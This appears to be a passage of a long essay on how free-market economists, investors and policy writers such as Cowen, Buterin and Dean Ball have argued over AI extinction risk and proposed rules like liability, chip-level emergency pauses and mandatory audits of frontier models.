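Caplan has already underestimated AI once. In January 2023 he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would reliably get top marks on Caplan's economics exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on one. Caplan admitted he was surprised by how fast the technology was moving, but he did not start to fear it.

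### Cowen asks the worriers to invest

Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody could predict the effects of a change as large as AI, and that America should go ahead, partly because China would. Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which means reasoning from "we cannot know what will happen" to "it will be fine". Aschenbrenner noted that Cowen had once been just as sure that nobody could forecast AI progress, that he had been wrong, and that the people who did foresee it were now worried.

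Cowen then pressed people worried about AI to commit to their claims. On the podcast EconTalk, he asked Yudkowsky and his allies for a mathematical model of the danger. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he asked why they weren't betting against the stock market and complained that people so good at learning new subjects had never learned finance. He thought market prices gave their predictions "basically" no support.

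Cowen renewed the challenge in August 2026 in *Mistakes in financial economics* on Marginal Revolution. He wrote that worriers should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level, and recommended cheap ones that pay only in a severe crash. He expected most disasters to cause public alarm first, which would let the owner cash in "well before everyone dies". He suspected that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't believe things will be so bad.

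Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small but real chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Others objected that AI systems would already control the infrastructure by the time the public became alarmed. Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), found it absurd that people who see trouble coming years ahead would expect no one else to notice as it arrived.

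The value of the puts depends heavily on how much warning there will be. Suppose they cost $5,000 a year and pay $100,000 in a crash, which is a fair price if the chance of an ordinary crash is 5% a year. A worrier who adds a 1% chance of an AI panic should expect to get back $6,000 a year. If only a quarter of AI disasters leave time to cash in, that falls to $5,250. But sellers of puts usually charge more than the fair price. If the real chance of an ordinary crash is 4%, the worrier should expect only $4,250 back, and the puts will probably not pay out in time in an AI disaster.

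In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) thought Cowen had misunderstood what the worriers predict. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this creates a real risk of extinction. The first belief matters far more to investors, and worriers advised Yglesias to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, or options that pay if the market soars. In financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He found it a little embarrassing that their view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

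Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported much the same from Wall Street, where the prospect of a superintelligence powerful enough to end the world seemed "surprisingly bullish". Cowen had already rejected this answer, because people can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. He judged people's beliefs by their short positions instead, writing that "it is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul".

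By then, Aschenbrenner had made a very large market bet on AI through Situational Awareness, the hedge fund he founded. Cowen mentioned in a column for The Free Press that the fund lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026, but he was not especially worried by the loss. The loss is also little evidence about extinction, because share prices depend mainly on what happens before any extinction. This is the weakness of using market bets to test warnings of extinction.

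Cowen's test is fair to people who predict a series of worsening public disasters. They should expect those disasters to hurt share prices, and few of them seem to have acted on that expectation. The test is less useful for judging someone who, like Chivers, expects either a boom or a sudden end. Many people feared nuclear war in the 1960s without betting against the stock market, and they were not necessarily insincere.

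### Whether the economists changed their minds

None of the three appears to have come to support limits on AI. Cowen and Caplan changed their views on how fast AI would improve, but not on whether it might kill everyone. Cowen does expect significant costs, and he criticised people worried about AI for treating $100 billion in extra cybersecurity spending as too mundane to matter.

That September, his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok (2026) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. Aaronson thought the Singularity, a period of runaway technological change, had already begun, and he described his position on AI as, in large part, a long scream. The quotation suggests that Tabarrok took the alarm seriously, but quoting someone is not the same as asking for a law.

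Russ Roberts, the free-market economist who hosts EconTalk, comes closest to being a convert. According to Aschenbrenner, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel convinced Roberts on the programme that the risk was real. Hoel is not known as a libertarian, so Roberts seems to have responded to the argument without needing to hear it from a fellow libertarian. Accepting the risk does not commit him to any particular rule.

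### Peter Thiel changes sides

PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel was one of the most important early donors to Yudkowsky's institute. He gave it more than $1 million and helped pay for its conferences, but by the 2020s he was attacking the people he had funded. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he reportedly said that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as people of that type.

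Thiel's main worry is stagnation. He thinks invention has slowed badly outside computing and sees AI as the chief exception, so stopping it would end most of the remaining progress. He also fears that a government strong enough to stop dangerous technology everywhere would be a world tyranny. That is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's treaty, and a libertarian could hold it while fully accepting his warning of extinction.

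He already had money in AI while he was still a supporter, so his AI investments don't obviously explain the change. His firm, Founders Fund, was an early investor in DeepMind, whose founders met him through one of the institute's conferences.

Thiel is an unexpected messenger for the other side. He knew the arguments well and had paid to spread them, so his rejection should carry more weight with a free-market audience than that of someone like Andreessen, who was never sympathetic. Thiel is also much better known on the right than Yudkowsky.

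### Suspicion of people with no company

Critics can't easily accuse these writers of protecting a business, so the economists mostly ask whether a desire to belong to a group shapes their views. In 2024 Cowen wrote that the "sociology" of people worried about AI explained more than their arguments did. In 2026 he imagined one of them refusing to give up a dramatic fear because it was "the social glue that bonds my in-group together", though he said he disliked this kind of psychoanalysis.

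Like the participants in the 1978 pollution experiment, Cowen doubts both the speakers' sincerity and their judgement. If they bought put options, that would address only his doubt about their sincerity.

Donations are a weak explanation of Yudkowsky's behaviour. His institute does depend on donors who share its fears, including Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, and Andreessen's definition of a bootlegger covers anyone paid to raise the alarm. But Yudkowsky started the institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and turned against the idea when he decided it would be dangerous. In 2022 he announced that humanity would probably not survive, a message unlikely to attract donations. Alexander and Mowshowitz earn money from their blogs, but both had large readerships for other subjects.

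Some critics have a bigger stake than the people they criticise. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They published it on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, and began by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. (Barnett is the researcher who bet against Caplan.)

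A third line of attack is the label "effective altruist". Cowen lumped effective altruists, rationalists and "doomsters" together in 2024. *Hey Dario* (2026), in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, mocked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and introduced him as "the effective altruist", apparently on the assumption that readers needed no further explanation. The label hurts a libertarian rationalist more than it hurts Amodei. A reader who associates it with the left and applies it to Mowshowitz will take him for a habitual supporter of regulation and overlook his campaign against the Jones Act.

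Aschenbrenner advised Cowen to forget LessWrong and listen to the heads of the AI laboratories, who had built the technology and were also worried. But Andreessen suspects those executives of wanting a cartel. A free-market reader who distrusts the rationalists as a clique and the executives as profiteers will find few other worried people to believe.

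## Vitalik Buterin's appeal to crypto and techno-optimist readers

Vitalik Buterin can reach people who would not listen to an AI safety campaigner. At 19 he helped create Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) ranked as the second most valuable blockchain. A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain together, so that no single company or government can rewrite it. People who value this protection tend to distrust central control, whether by banks, governments or technology giants. Only a few companies can build frontier AI, so these people have a reason to worry about it even if they think extinction is far-fetched.

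### An exception for AI

Buterin (2023) replied to Marc Andreessen's October 2023 techno-optimist manifesto a month later, in *My techno-optimism*. He agrees that technology has done enormous good. His main evidence is the rise in life expectancy over the past century, which far exceeds the dips from two world wars, and he thinks delaying progress by even a decade does great harm. But he doesn't think the problems that come with progress fix themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar power became cheap after decades of deliberate effort. He argues that people have to choose which technologies to develop, because pursuing profit won't reliably lead to the right ones.

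Buterin treats AI as an exception because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. Whatever its goal, such a mind would probably want resources and safety, and humans use resources and threaten its safety. He cited a 2022 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5–10% on average. He admitted that the argument is speculative and has many steps, and concluded only that it is worth worrying about "at least a little bit". He also fears that even if people survived, they would end up as pets of the machines.

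Buterin's argument about dictatorship probably suits his readers best. Tyrants have always needed a lot of people to watch the population and fight their wars, and those people could refuse. OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let 500 officials control a whole country. A libertarian can accept this argument without believing anything unusual about machines. But it also gives libertarians a reason to oppose AI rules, since rules could give a government the control over AI that Buterin fears. He therefore needed remedies that would not make governments much stronger.

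### d/acc and e/acc

Buterin calls his answer "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others. He wants to speed up technologies that let people protect themselves without relying on a powerful protector. For example, clean indoor air and quick vaccines would reduce the case for lockdowns and mandates, and secure software would leave less reason to spy on people to catch hackers. He compares this to Switzerland, a decentralised country whose mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbours.

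Buterin coined the name "d/acc" in reply to "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology in general to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes as "Beff Jezos". Buterin shares the movement's impatience with drug regulators but is much less comfortable with its enthusiasm for weapons, which he thinks makes sense only if America will always be the most powerful country and always in the right.

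Many accelerationists expect competition to keep AI from concentrating power. Buterin doubts this because of what happened at Ethereum. Its developers want several independent versions of its software so that no single version dominates. The share of the most popular one, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only after people worked to reduce it. He called this the "old libertarian dream" of social pressure doing the job of an antitrust regulator. He expects concentration to be a worse problem in AI, because a system that improves itself could pull far ahead of its rivals. His argument is more awkward for free-marketeers than a regulator's complaint about monopoly because he tried to make their preferred solution work.

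He also ran nine polls across three social media platforms, asking whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let one group monopolise it with a ten-year head start. Depending on the poll, the group was a company, a government or an international body. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. These were small polls of people who follow Buterin, and nobody could vote for unrestricted development, so they don't show that his readers want a pause. They do suggest why licensing is unpopular with such people, who may see a licence as the first step to a monopoly. Buterin wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI might be more popular.

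### Rules he would accept

Buterin's first comments on SB 1047 were friendly. After Musk endorsed the California bill in August 2024, Buterin asked him for evidence that it would restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate* reported that, on Buterin's "charitable read", the bill would ensure safety testing and stop the release of models with dangerous capabilities. He also praised the bill for separating "critical harm" from AI's other bad effects, according to bitbank's *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*, whose headline describes both men as supporters.

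Five months later, his view of the bill was more mixed. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) still thought its cost thresholds would have spared most open-source developers, but he now considered them fragile because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained an excellent model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. He also thought militaries were the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

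In the same essay, Buterin answered a complaint from AI safety advocates, who thought d/acc would take decades while superintelligence might be five or six years away. If they were right, speeding up good technology would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow down the dangerous kind. His first proposal was legal liability. He noted that libertarian-leaning economists often support it (Robin Hanson's "foom liability" is one example). He considered four groups who might pay for harm.

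| Who would pay | Reason in favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They decide what the AI does, so they would prefer tools that stay under their control | Some are anonymous, and many could never pay for a catastrophe |
| Companies that offer AI as a service | They have money and can influence how safe a model is | The rule would not reach people who run open models themselves |
| Developers | They also have money and influence | They lose control of an open model once they publish it |
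| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | Everyone would have a reason to secure their computers and laboratories | The victims of a break-in would pay for it |

Nate Soares pointed out that liability does little about extinction. For that risk, Buterin described a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He would support this stronger measure only if he became convinced that liability was not enough.

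Under Buterin's proposal, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so officials could not shut down one company and spare another, and would find it difficult to exempt an army. The scheme would exclude home computers, and Buterin thought the nuisance of a weekly check-in would discourage anyone from extending it to them.

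Buterin reconciles the pause with his distrust of central power by proposing three bodies that could stop everyone at once but could not choose winners. He prefers this arrangement to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the AI race and then force limits on China. If people must accept limits, Buterin wants those limits to apply equally to everyone.

A strict libertarian could still object that each body has a veto over the world's AI industry and might withhold its signature to win an unrelated concession. If each body independently had a 1% chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 3% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to about 0.03%, but in a real emergency two bodies would have to refuse instead of one. Governments would also have to force chipmakers to install the component, so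 the scheme involves plenty of state power even if no official can direct it at a particular company.

Buterin regards both proposals as stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. In the meantime, he wants people to build defences against hacking, engineered disease and mass persuasion, which he lists as the ways an AI might seize power.

### His disagreements in 2026

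Buterin debated Verdon on a podcast that Andreessen's firm, a16z, republished in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* According to Coinlive, he said that reaching artificial general intelligence in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable, and he doubted that humanity could choose the slower path.

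In November Buterin argued against a plan from the safety side. Scott Alexander had defended what he calls "Plan C", in which companies that take safety seriously race ahead, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that this amounts to the nationalist case for winning the race, since in both, people who are sure of their own goodness build the dangerous technology first. He appealed to a principle he had learned partly from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A plan that depends on the right side winning fails that test because every side thinks it is the right one.

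Buterin's alternatives are closer to the politics of his crypto readers. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists wider defences, broader access to open-weight AI and splitting up the weights of models. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open weights are hard to reconcile with the fear of catastrophe, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer publishes it. A pause on industrial chips would still limit how many copies could run, but not those on home computers.

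Buterin also wrote in the essay that Alexander had been one of his top five heroes since he was a teenager, so he did not come to AI risk independently, through cryptocurrency alone. Still, he is willing to contradict Alexander in public, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a follower of the rationalists.

### His wealth and the Shiba Inu money

Buterin's fortune is mostly in cryptocurrency, and he runs no AI company. A sceptic could object that d/acc recommends the kind of product his industry makes. The 2025 essay has a section on what crypto could contribute, including privacy tools, prediction markets and secure software. This objection applies much less to the rules he would accept, because liability doesn't require a blockchain and he mentioned one in the chip scheme only as an optional extra. Slower AI might also help Ethereum slightly by leaving more engineers and investors for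 other technologies, but that is a weak motive.

Buterin's donation to the Future of Life Institute came from a vast quantity of coins that the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him unasked. He gave away much of this holding in 2021, when the price soared. The institute's share was worth about $665 million on paper, but selling that many coins pushes down their price, so the institute could raise less than that in cash. Buterin described the coins as a "large accidental windfall" that also paid for two health projects, CryptoRelief and Balvi.

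Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute is weaker evidence of sincerity than its size suggests, because he never earned the cryptocurrency he donated and could not easily have sold all of it. But he could have kept a great deal, and he gave it two years before the pause letter made the institute famous. He also gains nothing financially if the institute's campaigns succeed. The donation does give free-market readers a different reason for suspicion, since they could reasonably see him as a patron of the movement whose fears he shares.

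### Praise and adoption

Reviewers liked the first essay. Fortune counted it among his "important treatises", and Unchained, a crypto news outlet, welcomed him back to prominence after years of crypto headlines dominated by fraudsters. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought people on both sides of the AI argument had found it reasonable. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, so its approval is weak evidence of what free-market audiences thought.

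Verdon was not persuaded. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* reports his argument that fast, competitive progress spreads power better than safeguards do, and that slowing down would let less scrupulous people get ahead. The article also notes that a handful of companies make the chips and own the largest computing clusters, which blockchains do not change. This concentration weakens Buterin's hopes for decentralised AI but makes his proposed emergency pause more practical, because governments would have only a few manufacturers to regulate. Verdon has a financial interest in the debate because his company, Extropic, develops computing hardware for AI.

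Investors gave Buterin a platform but did not take his side. Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, took part in the debate, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. He also appears in an episode titled *The Case Against an AI Pause*. Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at the firm, gave Buterin comments on *My techno-optimism*, as did Soares. Krishnan still opposed the superintelligence statement two years later. He may have liked the essay anyway, but there is no sign that Buterin made him more open to limits on AI.

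Buterin's d/acc has had some practical uptake. Ethereum's developer conference held a d/acc day in November 2024, and *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) records the panel that ended it. Hanson and Dourado are both economists with free-market readers, though Hanson's presence does not mean he had changed his mind about AI. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First created a founders' programme called "def/acc", which is better evidence of uptake because it involves an outside organisation. A small d/acc research group also studies the philosophy. Balvi doesn't count as uptake, since Buterin funded it from his own windfall before he had coined the term.

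All of these people took up the part of d/acc that involves building things, which technologists were happy to do anyway. Verdon, Lazzarin and Krishnan do not appear to have endorsed Buterin's proposed liability rules or emergency pause. As of spring 2026, no formal proposal to change Ethereum directly addressed AI governance.

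## Dean Ball's support for rules against catastrophe

Dean Ball attacked SB 1047 within days of its introduction in February 2024, and by May 2026 he wanted the state to manage the risk of an AI catastrophe. He explained most of the steps in this change publicly, so he is probably the best-documented case of a free-market sceptic who came to support rules for frontier AI. Unlike the libertarian rationalists, he publicly opposed such rules before supporting them.

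### From SB 1047 to the New York Times

Ball worked on state and local policy at Stanford's Hoover Institution when Scott Wiener introduced the bill. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he objected to the first draft's requirement that developers rule out dangerous capabilities before training. To show how hard that would be, he had GPT-4 write an email for a supposed IT director at a wastewater plant, telling all employees to reset their passwords. A hacker could have used the email for phishing, and the model had no way to detect that. He pointed out that Apple cannot guarantee that a MacBook it has not built yet will never help a criminal.

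Tyler Cowen published a shorter version of Ball's case on Marginal Revolution that April, as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Ball wrote that the bill existed to satisfy a small group of people who feared extinction, and he called the rogue models and escaping software it addressed "the stuff of science fiction".

Ball's opposition softened as Wiener amended the bill. He later told 80,000 Hours that by the end he could see "a plausible case" for it. He still opposed it moderately, because he was less sure than its supporters about the risks, thought its liability rules were premature, and disliked using computing power to decide which models it covered. After the veto, he worried that AI regulation would become another left-wing cause, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he sits on the board.

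In 2025 Ball spent five months at the White House as the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, which Donald Trump announced on 23 July. He had left by 24 September, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview and explained why he supported SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047.

Ball went further on 4 May 2026 in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, a New York Times article he wrote with Ben Buchanan, who had advised Joe Biden on AI. They asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). SB 1047 would have required audits, unlike SB 53, so on this point Ball had moved towards the bill he once wanted defeated. On 5 May he published *Before Leviathan Wakes*, his fullest defence of his position.

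### What changed his mind

Ball puts the most emphasis on OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024, within about a month of the last amendments to SB 1047. The model reasoned through a problem before answering. After using o1 a little, Ball concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was "well within sight". The host, Rob Wiblin, took him to mean that dangers Ball had placed some years away might arrive soon.

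Working in the White House also affected Ball. He told Wiblin that he had once heard the journalist Ezra Klein describe government as an enterprise in managing risk, and that his time there had been a "visceral lesson" in this. He came to think the state is best placed to deal with catastrophes, especially unlikely ones that markets and insurance handle badly.

Ball's support for these rules is consistent with his general view that government should mostly react to problems it can see. He worries that a law will lock in its drafters' assumptions about what AI is. For example, future models might gain new skills by processing far more text at once, in which case today's rules might still fit, or by rewriting themselves as they work, which would call for quite different rules. But he makes exceptions for well-defined dangers. He thinks governments are right to replace encryption that quantum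 computers will one day break, and he considers cybersecurity and biosecurity somewhat vaguer cases of the same kind.

Ball mentions "reaching mutual understanding" with the people behind SB 1047 and others in AI safety. In theory, they should have been poor at persuading him, since he already knew what they would say. On a Lawfare podcast with Ball after the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier called the bill a "litmus test" for acceptance in the AI safety community, and Ball had failed it. They seem to have persuaded him anyway, through a long argument in which they also made concessions.

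Ball's account does not mention Elon Musk, a much more famous messenger. Ball continued to oppose SB 1047 after Musk endorsed it, but a new model changed his outlook a few weeks later. This fits the vaccine experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues, in which information worked better than endorsements. But this is Ball's own recollection, and most people would rather say that evidence persuaded them than that a celebrity did. SB 53 also required less than SB 1047, so the differences between the bills partly explain why he opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53.

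### Four reasons for a state role

Ball gives four reasons in *Before Leviathan Wakes* for wanting the state to deal with catastrophic risk. The first is that mass death and destruction are very bad. The second is that national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state, so even people who want a minimal state should accept a role for it here.

Ball's third argument is economic. He imagines that a criminal uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims, and it has no financial reason to care about the rest of the damage. If the chance of such an attack were one in 1,000 each year (an invented figure), the expected damage would be $5 billion a year, but the company's expected loss would be only $0.8 billion. A precaution that removed the danger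 for $2 billion a year would leave society $3 billion better off and the company $1.2 billion worse off. Nate Soares makes the same argument about extinction, after which nobody could collect anything, but Ball's version applies to disasters that free-market readers may find more believable.

The fourth reason, which Ball thinks may matter most, is that the security agencies will step in whatever libertarians say. He had just watched the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, declare Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to drop two limits from its contract. The limits barred the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human involvement. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Mounk pointed out that the supply chain risk label is usually for firms like Huawei that the Chinese state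 effectively controls. Ball told him that government control of AI would be like government ownership of every bank, with officials able to see and block everything people spent.

Ball fears a state monopoly on frontier AI more than he fears rules. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger only delay government action briefly, and then have no say when officials panic. He would rather they help write narrow rules before then.

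Events soon confirmed half of this, because the state did step in. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he complained that the government had imposed worldwide export controls on frontier models with "about 90 minutes' notice". Officials were also setting up a voluntary testing programme with classified details, run mainly by the intelligence agencies. It is much less clear that narrow rules would have held the state back, because federal officials acted even though California already had SB 53. A critic could also argue that every rule gives the agencies a basis for further control.

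### Cowen's "perpetual interference"

Ball took his summary of this strategy from *A simple model of AI governance*, a short post Cowen wrote for Marginal Revolution in March 2026. Cowen trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any administration, but he expects the federal government to "lunge and take over the whole thing" if it feels it has no say. He therefore wants "perpetual interference" that can last, is at least somewhat useful for safety, and gives governments some control "and the feeling of control, but not too much control".

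In the post, Cowen does not endorse any law, agency or test, mention the private bodies that Ball favours, or say that a catastrophe is likely. Someone who thought AI was harmless but feared nationalisation could accept nearly all of his reasoning. The post is the closest Cowen has come to supporting limits on AI, and his reason was distrust of government.

The "feeling of control" is the weak part of Cowen's phrase. Rules that exist partly to keep officials calm may not do much for safety, and officials who notice this may ask for more rules. One of Ball's readers on Hyperdimensional complained that the whole phrase was too vague to mean anything, but Ball wrote that he could not put it better himself. He had backed SB 53 about six months before Cowen's post, so the post gave him a slogan but cannot have caused his original change of mind.

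### Private bodies between the state and the laboratories

Ball proposes putting private institutions between the government and the companies that build frontier AI. He says little in the essay about how they would work, but he had described the idea to Wiblin the previous autumn. The government would charter private organisations to inspect AI companies and would audit the inspectors. The model is bank supervision, in which an examiner looks at how the whole business manages risk and sends it a list of "matters requiring attention". Ball prefers this to approving products one at a time, as regulators do with drugs, because AI products change constantly.

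He would also use research and development spending, rather than the computing power behind each model, to decide which companies the rules cover. Research spending is tax-deductible, so companies record it carefully and, if anything, tend to overstate it. A company that understated it to escape inspection would pay more tax.

A libertarian might like that officials would never handle the models themselves and that several inspectors could compete. But if companies choose and pay their own inspectors, competition could undermine the scheme, because the most lenient inspector may win the most business. Ball opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the danger of capture. He expects interest groups to use such a regulator to protect jobs, as he thinks they have already done with laws against AI therapy.

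### What he still rejects

Ball still dislikes nearly all other AI regulation, including rules on discrimination or pricing by algorithm, and he opposes taxes meant to protect jobs from AI. In the May essay he also opposed pauses and bans. A month later he sounded a little more flexible, telling The Cognitive Revolution that he was intrigued by a "no-action letter" from the Federal Trade Commission, a public signal that it would not treat a narrowly defined joint slowdown as a cartel. That would remove a legal obstacle to a voluntary slowdown without calling for one. He also warned that companies could present anti-competitive moves as safety measures, and accused Anthropic of having done so.

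Ball expects superintelligence and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 80% or 90%, but he does not believe that AI itself will try to kill people. He thinks an AI that wanted power would be more likely to create enormous economic value than to start a war, because the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses.

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, asked in a comment on the essay why Ball was so sceptical when several leading AI scientists were worried. Ball replied on Hyperdimensional that researchers had made more progress on controlling AI than many of them had expected a decade earlier. He also thought knowledge would stay scattered, which would limit what any one system could know. The owner of a chip factory, for example, would insist that its AI agents share nothing with rival factories. Ball doubted that extra intelligence solves practical problems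 without limit. He made an exception for biology, where he admitted that an AI might design a weapon that could wipe out humanity.

*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a LessWrong reply to another of Ball's essays, objects that he shows only that AI will not be all-powerful, while AI would only have to be better than people to be dangerous. The objection has some force against the points he made to Beyer, since a system that knows little about chip factories could still know enough biology to be dangerous.

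### How the free-market right answered

The harshest reaction came from accelerationists. After the New York Times article, many of Ball's former allies in the e/acc movement went on X to call him a turncoat and a "safetyist" who would bring in Luddite tyranny, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*. Ball said he had been accused of being a "closet Democrat" or "closet EA" (effective altruist), or of secretly pursuing regulatory capture. These are attempts to expel him, as Republicans expelled Bob Inglis, and if they succeed, his next endorsement will be less persuasive.

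The charge that Ball is an effective altruist does not fit well. He doubts extinction risk, publicly opposed the 2025 statement against superintelligence and is often criticized by AI safety writers. The charge does have a small basis, since *Biography* lists METR, a group that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, among those he advises.

The think tanks were quieter, and neither Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute nor Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and another prominent critic of AI rules, appears to have answered Ball by name. Thierer published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with R Street on 8 June, five weeks after Ball's essay. He treats calls for central management or state ownership as something that every technological revolution eventually produces. Ball also opposes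 state ownership, which he calls the "ultimate dystopia", so the two differ mainly on whether narrow rules prevent it or lead to it.

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute worried that there are few clear limits on the government's power to punish frontier AI companies, which puts free speech at risk. He considered guardrails on government "equally as urgent" as those on companies, which leaves room for some rules on companies. The concern is close to Ball's own, but officials had given Cato plenty of reason to raise it without his influence.

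Some on the right criticized Ball as too favorable to AI and the companies building it. *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, in the traditionalist magazine Chronicles, faults him for trusting AI companies more than the federal government, and cites the surveillance advertising that unregulated technology firms have already produced. Compact asked how a classical liberal could welcome a technology that might remake the world from the top down. Ball replied that a reasonable person could also have opposed the Industrial Revolution, though it turned out well in the end.

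### Whether he had anything to gain

Ball owned no AI company when he changed his mind, and his employers do not explain the change in any obvious way.

| When | Ball's position | Where he worked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Strongly against SB 1047 | Hoover Institution |
| August 2024 | Moderately against SB 1047 | Mercatus Center |
| September 2025 | For SB 53 | Foundation for American Innovation |
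| May 2026 | For mandatory audits of frontier models | Foundation for American Innovation |
| June 2026 | Interested in antitrust relief for a narrow slowdown | About to join OpenAI |

Hoover is a conservative research institute, and Mercatus is a free-market one at Cowen's university. Neither would have rewarded Ball for supporting regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, posted *Before Leviathan Wakes* on its website, so by then he was not defying his employer. His biography lists employers and affiliations but no donors, and a think tank's donors may well have invested in AI.

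He had smaller interests too. His biography also lists the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute among the groups he advises, and mandatory audits would increase demand for that kind of expertise. He told 80,000 Hours that he would bet in financial markets on his view of the future, so he may have had money invested in AI without owning a company. A libertarian sceptic who comes to support AI rules is also more useful to newspapers than one who doesn't.

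The stronger objection is that Ball may have written the May articles to help him get a job. On 19 June 2026, about six weeks after the essay, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that he would lead a new policy team at OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But he had spent much of that spring defending Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and his support for SB 53 was already nine months old. Ball says he took the job because he could no longer think clearly about the frontier laboratories, which he sees as a new centre of power, without working inside one.

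Critics on the left were no kinder to Ball. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile from Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, gives his title as Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI and notes that he kept a "non-resident" fellowship at his old think tank. Ball says he can still write publicly, and OpenAI did not ask to review his June podcast before its release. Even so, free-market readers now have the same reason to discount his views on frontier AI as those of any other OpenAI executive, a reason they did not have when he wrote *Before Leviathan Wakes*.

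## Musk and Altman back a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI, and within hours Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The three run rival companies and distrust one another, so their agreement was more surprising than most endorsements from executives. Most of the American right responded by asking what the three men stood to gain.

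### Musk's summer

Musk had shown little interest in a slowdown that summer. In a July interview he talked about enjoying the ride, and at a G20 meeting on 1 September he warned against heavy regulation. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves. Musk's first reply brought up a "psy op" (a campaign of psychological manipulation), but he soon changed his tone.

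Listeners were unlikely to learn much from Musk's support for Amodei. By Calvert's reasoning, it should have been persuasive, because Musk had spoken against regulation only 11 days earlier. But he had also warned about AI since 2014, signed the pause letter, endorsed SB 1047 and sued three states over AI laws, so listeners could already find a Musk statement to support almost any view.

### What Amodei proposed

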